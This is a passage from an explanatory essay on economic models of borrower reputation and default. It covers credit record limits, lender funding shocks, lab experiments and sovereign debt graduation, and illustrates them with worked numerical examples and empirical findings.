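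Savings can't replace this loan, because after a default the borrower could only lend, and in years when the interest rate is negative he would lend 11 to get 10 back. The interest rates in the example are exaggerated, but Bloise and colleagues show that the effect can survive when the average rate is positive. The rate does have to vary. Other economists have proved that debt again collapses with one safe bond and a constant interest rate, so a shortage of insurance is not enough by itself to sustain debt.

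Bulow and Rogoff's result therefore still holds for a borrower who can save safely at a steady interest rate above the growth rate. A household that defaults on a credit card is in a similar position if it has income to spare, because it can still open a savings account.

### Why refuse a borrower who would repay?

The argument so far assumes that nobody will lend to a defaulter again. That is reasonable when borrowers' types are hidden, but if everyone already knows that all borrowers are strategic, lenders learn nothing about a borrower's type from a default. A lender will then refuse a defaulter only if he expects to lose money on the next loan.

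Bhaskar and Thomas study this problem in a market where each borrower and lender meet only once and records last for a limited time. In the United States, a bankruptcy stays on a person's credit record for seven or ten years, depending on the type. They cite a finding that 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus limit how long negative information stays on file. In their model, borrowers occasionally default by accident, so some always have bad records.

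Suppose that in their one-loan game g = 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and a default stays on record for three periods. If lenders refuse anyone with a default on record and accept everyone else, a clean record is worth about 10 (ignoring the rare accidents). If one lender deviates by offering a loan to someone with a bad record, a second default by that borrower would restart the three periods.

| Further periods of exclusion after this one | Cost of defaulting again | Does he repay? |
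|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | Yes |
| One | 1.5 | No |
| Two | 0.7 | No |

A borrower whose default is about to be cleared from his record has as much to lose as one with a clean record, so he would repay. If lenders can see exactly when he defaulted, they will lend to him because it is profitable. This shortens the exclusion from three periods to two, which reduces the cost of a default to 1.7. Defaulting gains a borrower 2, so every borrower defaults and nobody lends.

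Longer records don't solve the problem. With a ten-period record, lenders would accept borrowers in their last period of exclusion, then those in the period before, and so on until no borrower was excluded. Each lender acts sensibly, but together they remove the punishment that makes lending safe. The proof excludes equilibria that would collapse if people's payoffs varied slightly, such as those in which indifferent lenders happen to treat borrowers in just the right way.

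Giving lenders less detail about a borrower's past can make lending possible again. Suppose lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the past three periods, not when. In the example, only a third of borrowers with a recent default would repay a new loan. A lender who gains 1 from a repayment and loses 3 from a default would lose about 1.7 on average by lending to them, so he refuses them all. The threat to cut off defaulters is then credible, so borrowers with clean records repay.

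If a default cost the lender less than 0.5, he would lend to people with bad records anyway. Bhaskar and Thomas offer several remedies. One is to make the record last longer, so that a larger share of the people on it would default. Another is for lenders to accept some of these borrowers at random. Most would default again, raising the share of bad risks until lenders no longer gained by lending to the group. Borrowers do well under this arrangement, but lenders may earn little.

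One stranger remedy is to give people with several defaults the same rating as people with none. Someone with a single default would then want to default again, so lenders would have good reason to refuse him. A more practical rule would bar lenders from approaching borrowers, so that borrowers had to apply. Among people with bad records, those who plan to default gain more from a loan and are keener to apply, so lenders would be suspicious of any application from someone with a bad record.

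Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, extend the theory to sellers, builders and others whom customers must trust. They cite several studies in which people's credit scores and borrowing jumped when a bankruptcy disappeared from their records, so the time limits do remove information that lenders use. According to the unravelling argument, lenders who knew and used the exact dates would lend freely to people whose records were about to be cleared. The sudden jump suggests that lenders were not doing this. But lenders may also have taken a past bankruptcy as a sign of what the person was like, which the theory leaves out.

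### Lenders who may run out of money

To repay, a borrower also has to believe that the lender will still be lending next time. In the Federal Reserve discussion paper *Financing Repeat Borrowers*, Jain and Saboury (2022) examine a single lender who can't promise this because the cost of raising money varies. The borrower learns the lender's next cost before deciding whether to repay.

Suppose each loan lets the borrower produce 150, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.8. If the borrower is sure of a loan every period, the lender can ask for at most 0.8 × 150 = 120. At that repayment, the borrower keeps 30 a period and future loans are worth exactly 120 to him, so he would default on any larger demand.

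Suppose the lender's cost is 105 in normal times and higher in a credit crunch. Each normal period has a 10% chance of being followed by a crunch, and a crunch has a 50% chance of continuing each period.

If a loan in a crunch costs the lender 130, he loses 10 on it. He still lends, because stopping would damage repayment in normal times. If the cost rises to 145, his losses would exceed the profits he expects afterwards, so a promise to keep lending is not credible. He then lends only in normal times, even though a loan in a crunch would still produce more than it cost.

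A crunch does damage before the lender stops lending. A borrower who learns that one is coming will repay only 80, because his next loan may be several periods away. If each crunch had an 80% chance of continuing, he would repay only about 53. The lender accepts these partial payments and resumes lending later, so the arrangement includes some default. Jain and Saboury conclude that rare, long recessions can do more harm to this kind of lending than frequent, short ones.

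The theory is meant to apply to microfinance, where lenders make small loans without collateral and repayment earns the borrower another loan. In the Andhra Pradesh crisis of 2010, repayment fell from nearly 100% to 10% or less after the state government restricted microfinance lenders. Banks then stopped funding the lenders, and the trouble spread to the rest of India. Large lenders delayed new loans while assuring customers that the money was coming. The state's action alone could explain the first wave of defaults. The lenders' need to reassure customers elsewhere is better evidence for the theory, as is a field study by Karlan and Zinman, which found that borrowers were more likely to repay when they knew another loan would follow.

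### An experiment in which defaulters can keep investing

Brown and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting*, tested what happens when a defaulter no longer needs the lender. They recruited 186 students in the Netherlands and California, and paired each lender with one borrower for seven periods. As in other laboratory lending games, everyone knew which period was the last.

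The lender received 10 points each period and could lend any part of them. Investing tripled the loan. The lender set the repayment, and the borrower could refuse the offer, accept and repay, or accept and default. Under strong exclusion, a defaulter had to consume the proceeds at once, so he needed a new loan to invest again. Under weak exclusion, he kept the original loan and went on investing it until the end.

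Suppose the lender offers a loan of 10 and asks for 20 back. A borrower who repays earns 10 in that period. If he defaults under strong exclusion, he earns 30 but may never get another loan. If he defaults under weak exclusion, he earns 20 in every period and an extra 10 at the end, when he cashes in his capital. Like the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model, he can do better by keeping the lender's money than by repaying to get future loans.

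Brown and Serra-Garcia assumed that some borrowers would repay out of fairness and that lenders couldn't identify them. Under strong exclusion, lenders should then be able to offer the full 10 from the start. Under weak exclusion, they could start with small loans and increase them after each repayment, so that a selfish borrower would always have a larger loan to wait for. Or they could start with a large loan and lend again only to those who repaid it.

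| | Strong exclusion | Weak exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lender offers a first loan | 99% | 90% |
| Borrower accepts it | 89% | 76% |
| Borrower repays it, if he accepted | 84% | 65% |
| Loans made and repaid in each of the first five periods | 48% | 12% |
| Average loan | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Lender's average earnings per period | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| Borrower's average earnings per period | 18.0 | 20.2 |

Lasting relationships were four times as common under strong exclusion. Under weak exclusion, lenders earned barely more than the 10 they would have had without lending, while borrowers did better. Lenders charged almost the same interest in both cases. They typically asked for a repayment of twice the loan, which divided the gain equally.

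The evidence on small first loans supports the theory less clearly. Nearly 70% of first offers were below 5 under weak exclusion, compared with 49% under strong exclusion, but borrowers under weak exclusion often rejected small first loans. In relationships that lasted, the average loan grew from 5.8 in the first period to 7.6 in the fifth under weak exclusion, and from 6.5 to 8.6 under strong exclusion. Because loans also grew when the threat of exclusion was strong, lenders' caution with a new partner may explain the pattern better than the borrower's ability to reinvest.

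Lenders also still offered another loan about 61% of the time after a default under both rules, compared with about 97% of the time after a repayment. The difference between the treatments therefore came mainly from what a defaulter could do without a new loan.

In further sessions with 144 students, two lenders competed for each borrower and could see how he had treated both of them. Lasting relationships made up 50% under strong exclusion and 35% under weak exclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each version had only six independent groups, and Brown and Serra-Garcia calculated that they would have needed 27 to detect a gap of that size reliably. Competition lowered the repayment lenders asked for from twice the loan to about 1.3 times, which left borrowers with less to gain by defaulting.

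## What changes when lending has no last date?

In a finite model, the strategic borrower is certain to default at the last date, and everything that happens earlier follows from that. Few real borrowers face a known last date. A government expects to be selling bonds thirty years from now, and a shopkeeper rarely knows which bank loan will be his last.

When lending has a last date, thresholds like those in Kreps and Wilson are calculated backward from it, so postponing that date only adds periods at the start. Without a last date, this calculation has no starting point, and something else has to determine when a strategic borrower defaults.

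### A record that is not yet worth protecting

Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, examined a finite but very long series of loans. He kept a last date because an endless series has many extra equilibria that finite series do not approach as they get longer.

In this model, each borrower needs money for a new project every period. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones that lose money on average, and some can choose between the two. Lenders see only whether a borrower has ever defaulted, not his type, project or profit. A lender can destroy the output of a borrower who doesn't pay, so everyone who can pay does, and the hidden decision is how much risk to take with the lender's money.

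Suppose each loan is 100, and lenders need to get 100 back on average. The safe project returns 110. The risky project has an 80% chance of returning 120 and otherwise returns nothing. With only one loan, a borrower who could choose between them would pick the risky project even if he paid no interest, because he would gain 16 on average instead of 10.

Over many loans, he also has future credit to lose. A default proves that he is not one of the safe borrowers, and nobody lends to him again. If he owes R and his future credit is worth V, the safe project gives him 110 − R + V, and the risky one gives him 0.8 × (120 − R + V). He prefers the safe project if

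R − V ≤ 70.

Suppose 40% of new borrowers have only risky projects, almost all the others have only safe ones, and the discount factor is 0.8. The first lenders charge 8.7% interest. A fifth of the remaining risky borrowers default each period, so borrowers with clean records become a safer group and their interest rate falls. A borrower who can choose his project faces the following terms while the last date is far away.

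| Period | Owed on a loan of 100 | Value of future credit | Project he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.7 | 25.3 | Risky |
| 6 | 103.7 | 33.0 | Risky |
| 7 | 103.1 | 34.3 | Safe |
| 12 | 101.1 | 38.0 | Safe |

The borrower chooses risky projects for the first six periods, and has only a 26% chance of getting through them without a default. If he does, his record is worth protecting, so he switches to safe projects. He returns to risky projects in the last five periods, whether the series lasts fifty periods or five hundred.

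Here a strategic borrower behaves badly at the start, which is when he behaved best in the game with fixed loan terms. He does so because new borrowers pay high interest, which makes future credit less valuable. Without risky borrowers pushing up the rate, he would choose safe projects from the first period. Diamond concludes that lenders have most reason to use covenants and close monitoring with new borrowers.

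The borrower's patience matters too. With a discount factor of 0.7, he would never switch to safe projects, even if he could always borrow at par.

### A government whose type can change

Amador and Phelan remove the last date. In their model, a country has a steady income and its government is either committed or strategic. A committed government never defaults, while a strategic one may default at any time. Each year, a committed government replaces a strategic one with probability ε, and a strategic government replaces a committed one with probability δ. Lenders can't see these changes.

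A default wipes out the debt, and the only penalty is that the country's reputation falls to zero. The country can borrow again immediately, and its reputation can recover because a committed government may have taken over since the default.

Lenders have a fixed belief about how much a committed government borrows, given its debt and the price of its bonds. A strategic government borrows the same amount, because lenders would take any other amount as proof that it is strategic. It therefore chooses only when to default.

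It can't have a predictable date for this while its reputation is still growing. If lenders expected every strategic government to default on a certain day, a government that paid on that day would prove itself committed. A strategic government would then rather pay and enjoy the better terms. It therefore defaults at random, which requires it to be indifferent between defaulting and carrying on. Starting again without debt is worth the same to it whenever it defaults, so carrying on must also be worth the same at every date. This means that its consumption has to stay constant:

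income − payments due + money from new bonds = c*.

In the main example, ε is 1%, δ is 2%, and lenders want a return of 1% after allowing for defaults. About a fifth of the debt falls due each year, and a committed government borrows more the further the interest rate is below 15%. For a country with an annual income of 100, the formulas give roughly these figures.

| Years since default | Debt | Interest rate | Payments due per year | Raised from new bonds per year | Left over |
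|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.5% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 8.6% | 8.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| 31 | 78 | 3.0% | 16.3 | 16.6 | 0.3 |

The country owes more each year, but its bonds also sell for more, so the government always has 0.3 left over. When a strategic government defaults, foreigners are still sending the country more money than they receive from it. Some real governments have defaulted in that position, which is hard to explain with standard models of sovereign debt.

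Lenders' beliefs have to change at the rate that produces these bond prices. Write h for the rate at which strategic governments default. With a reputation of π, lenders expect defaults at the rate x = (1 − π) × h. While the country keeps paying, its reputation changes each year by

ε × (1 − π) + π × (x − δ).

The first term accounts for the chance that a committed government has replaced a strategic one, and −πδ accounts for the chance of the opposite change. The remaining part, πx, is what lenders learn from seeing no default. If they expected no defaults, they would learn nothing from repayment.

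In the example, lenders initially put the probability of default at about 14% a year. A strategic government becomes more likely to default the longer it has been paying, but a longer record without default also makes it less likely that the government is strategic. The second effect is stronger, so the risk to lenders falls.

The country's reputation reaches 1 after 31 years, a point Amador and Phelan call the "graduation date". Any strategic government would have defaulted by then, and one that takes power later defaults at once. Further repayment adds nothing to the country's reputation, and lenders face a constant 2% annual risk that the government's type will change. Debt eventually reaches 100 and consumption falls to about 97, because committed governments have to make payments on debt that strategic ones would default on.

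When lending has no last date, a strategic government still reaches a point where it is certain to default, but that point depends on the country's record, and lending continues afterwards. In the example, a country that has just defaulted has less than a 10% chance of graduating without another default, and takes almost 200 years on average to graduate.

A strategic government never makes a net payment to foreigners, so unlike Bulow and Rogoff's borrower, it has no repayments to avoid by defaulting and saving abroad. In normal times, it also gains nothing from a better reputation, because it has 0.3 left over at every stage before graduation.

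Reputation matters when circumstances change unexpectedly. Suppose a country's reputation is 0.6 and its income falls permanently, so that its debt now requires a reputation of 0.75. A strategic government defaults at once with a 50% chance. If the country keeps paying, Bayes' rule raises its reputation to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. After unexpected good news, by contrast, there is a period in which even a strategic government won't default.

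### Who decides what the government borrows?

In the three-date model, the honest borrower chooses his second loan, and lenders must predict his choice. Amador and Phelan instead take as given what lenders believe about how a committed government borrows. With this kind of assumption, Lukyanov's safe first loan would have worked at a reputation of 0.85. It failed because the honest borrower preferred not to take the second loan.

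Amador and Phelan check whether governments would follow the assumed rule. A strategic government always would. A committed one would if it were impatient enough, because lenders refuse to buy bonds from a government that borrows any other amount, and it would then have to pay its old debts out of its income. Lukyanov's borrower, too, would have wanted the second loan at a reputation of 0.85 if he had been more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

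The check still depends on lenders treating unexpected borrowing as a sign of a strategic government. That inference seems harsh if the government asks for less than expected, as it did with Lukyanov's last loan.

The general pattern doesn't depend on the exact rule, but it does require that a committed government borrow no more when its debt is higher, borrow more when bond prices are better, and be willing to borrow at the rates a risky country pays. Amador and Phelan prove that if a strategic government consumes more than the country's income, as it does in all their computed examples, it defaults at random until a graduation date.

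The numbers depend heavily on the rule. For bonds that pay interest forever, the model has an exact solution. If i is lenders' required return and r* is the highest interest rate at which a committed government will borrow, the graduation date is

T = ln((r* − i − δ) / ε) / (r* − i − δ − ε).

With i at 1% and δ at 2%, the solution gives these results.

| Highest rate a committed government will pay | Yearly chance that a committed government replaces a strategic one | Years to graduation | Strategic government's extra consumption |
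|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 23 | 13.5% of income |
| 10% | 1% | 32 | 9.1% of income |
| 15% | 0.1% | 40 | 1.0% of income |

The extra consumption is much larger than in the earlier example because this version lets a country borrow against all its future income. The strategic government's gain comes from the committed governments that will eventually repay the debt. If committed governments are unlikely to arrive soon, or are unwilling to borrow at high rates, the strategic government can gain less.

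### Paying only part of the debt

Most governments that default eventually pay their creditors something. In *Reputation and Partial Default*, Amador and Phelan (2021) suppose that bad luck sometimes forces even a committed government to cancel part of its debt. In their example, the government has a 0.5% chance each year of having to cancel a quarter of its debt and a 0.5% chance of having to cancel three-quarters. Lenders see the size of the cut (the haircut) but not the reason for it.

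If strategic governments never cancelled a quarter of their debt, lenders would conclude that any government that did so was committed. A strategic government could then reduce its debt and improve its reputation. It must therefore choose every size of cut some of the time, and be indifferent between them. Since a larger cut removes more debt, it must also damage the government's reputation more.

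After a partial default, the country resumes from the point at which it first had the smaller debt, so a larger default sets it back further. As a rough guide, in the table for full defaults, a country that cut its debt from 78 to 40 would go back from year 31 to year 20, and its interest rate would rise from 3% to 8.6%.

Bayes' rule determines how often strategic governments must make each cut. Suppose a cut has to lower a country's reputation from 0.8 to 0.5, and bad luck forces committed governments to make it at a rate of 0.5% a year. Strategic governments are a quarter as common as committed ones, so they must make the cut four times as often, at a rate of 2% a year, for half of all such cuts to come from each type.

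Larger cuts in repayment lead to larger falls in bond prices, no matter how often bad luck occurs, as long as the debt is low enough that a strategic government could have reached it without defaulting.

### What patience guarantees

Without hidden types, an endless series of loans has many possible outcomes. Suppose lenders expect a borrower to repay if he has never defaulted, and to keep defaulting once he has. They then lend only while his record is clean, so a patient borrower repays. But if every lender expects a default whatever the record, nobody lends. Manea, in *Reputation*, sets out the general result, due to Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin. If the one-loan game introduced at the start is repeated forever, a sufficiently patient borrower's average payoff per period could be anything from 0, with no lending, to 1, if he always gets a loan and repays it.

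Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a small doubt about the long-lived player's type can remove the outcomes that are bad for him. Suppose he might be a type who always takes the action he would most like to commit to. If he is patient enough, every Nash equilibrium gives him at least about as much as that commitment would.

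To see why, suppose for now that the borrower decides whether he would repay at the same moment as the lender decides whether to lend, and that everyone later learns both decisions. A lender refuses only if he thinks the chance of repayment is below 75%. If the borrower chose to repay, his reputation then rises by more than a third, by Bayes' rule. A reputation that starts at one in a thousand can rise this way at most 24 times, because a 25th increase would take it above 1. A borrower who always chooses to repay is therefore refused at most 24 times. With a discount factor of 0.99, missing the first 24 loans would lose him about 21% of the value of getting every loan. With a discount factor of 0.999, he would lose only 2.4%.

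In real lending, a borrower who gets no loan has nothing to repay, so lenders who refuse him don't learn whether he would have repaid, and can go on refusing. Fudenberg and Levine say their result needs modification when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, points out that in this kind of game the patient player's worst equilibrium payoff is zero, even when there is a small chance that he is committed.

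The guarantee can also fail if the relationship may end early. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that play may stop before the patient player has had enough periods to build a reputation. The eight-loan game had a similar problem, since a borrower who missed one loan never got another.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to payoffs, and a strategic player may behave quite differently from the committed type. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate the minimum frequency with which he takes the committed type's action. In the simultaneous lending game, if lenders need a 75% chance of repayment and defaulting doubles the borrower's payoff, this minimum is 60%, so the borrower can choose to default in up to 40% of periods and still earn as much on average as if he always repaid.

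### When every borrower is tempted

Pei removes the committed type. In his model, every seller gains by cheating a customer who trusts him, but some gain less than others. If we apply the model to lending, a borrower gets 1 if he defaults, 1 − θ if he repays, and 0 if he gets no loan. The cost of repaying, θ, is always positive, and only the borrower knows it.

If lenders knew θ, a patient borrower could average at most 1 − θ. When they don't know it, his highest possible average is close to

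(1 − qθ) × (1 − θ1) / (1 − qθ1),

where q is the chance of repayment that lenders require and θ1 is the lowest cost any borrower might have.

Suppose q is 0.75 and the cost is either 0.2 or 0.5. A borrower with the higher cost can average about 0.59, compared with 0.50 if lenders knew his type, by repaying in about 71% of periods, defaulting in 24% and getting no loan in 6%. A borrower with the lower cost can get only 0.80, the same as if lenders knew his type, because he has no better type to imitate.

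The formula doesn't contain the share of low-cost borrowers, so a sufficiently patient borrower can approach the same payoff however rare they are. If the lowest cost were 0.05, the borrower with a cost of 0.5 could average about 0.62, close to the 0.625 he would get if he could commit to repaying exactly 75% of the time.

In the equilibria Pei constructs, lenders forgive some defaults. Even the lowest-cost borrower sometimes defaults, so one default doesn't prove that a borrower has a high cost. A borrower can damage his reputation and rebuild it many times. The strategic borrower in Lukyanov's model can't, because a single default reveals his type and ends his credit.

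Pei's formula gives the best outcome, and equilibria with no lending are still possible.

### What happens after governments default?

In Amador and Phelan's model, a country can borrow as soon as it has defaulted, though it pays high interest and borrows little for years. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, found a similar pattern in records of 54,881 loans and bonds issued by 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. About two-thirds of defaulters got new credit from a foreign private lender within a year, usually before settling with their old creditors. The median wait was nine months.

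Earlier estimates ranged from three to seven years. Many relied on a country's total debt, which can fall while some lenders make new loans if the country repays others faster. Estimates also vary with the definition used. Dias, Richmond and Westfahl (2024), in *Duration of Capital Market Exclusion*, measured the wait from the settlement of a default. They found countries could return immediately by the loosest definition, but took several years by stricter ones. They assumed borrowing during a default was rare, whereas Graf von Luckner and Horn's individual loan records show it was common.

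Countries that defaulted still lost much of their access to foreign credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that more than half of a country's private foreign lenders never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53% on average and by about 90% in the fourth year, and it usually took more than a decade to recover. This fits Amador and Phelan's example fairly well, since debt there reaches only about 10% of annual income ten years after a default.

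The model fits interest rates less well. *Default Premium*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates the extra interest that defaulters pay after allowing for observed economic conditions. For 1970 to 2011, this premium was about 4 percentage points when they returned to the market and 2 points five years later. In Amador and Phelan's example, a country that has just defaulted pays about 11.5 points more than a graduate, and still pays 11 points more after five years. Different assumptions could reduce the premium, but its slow decline is harder to change because the interest rate can fall only as debt builds up.

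Graf von Luckner and Horn also found only moderate increases in borrowing costs. They extend Amador and Phelan's model by letting lenders differ in their tolerance for risk. In their version, the more cautious lenders leave after a default, and the country relies on lenders who specialise in distressed governments. The country then borrows less to keep its interest rate down. If the model is right, the rates that defaulters pay understate the cost of a lost reputation, because they don't reflect the loans that were never made.

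Some evidence supports the prediction about partial defaults. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign defaults*, examined 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Countries that imposed larger losses on creditors later paid significantly higher interest and waited longer to return to the market.

But these countries may also have been in worse economic trouble. Gordon and Guerron-Quintana (2025), in *Sovereign Default Intensity and Noise Bargaining*, report that defaults with large haircuts come with deeper recessions and last longer. Their explanation is that creditors tend to reject a large haircut in a short recession because they expect a better offer once the economy recovers, so large haircuts happen mainly in long recessions. Lenders might therefore charge more after a large haircut because the economy is weak, whatever they think of the government's honesty.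 Dias and colleagues find that both creditors' losses and the country's economic outlook affect how soon it can borrow again, so each explanation may be partly right.
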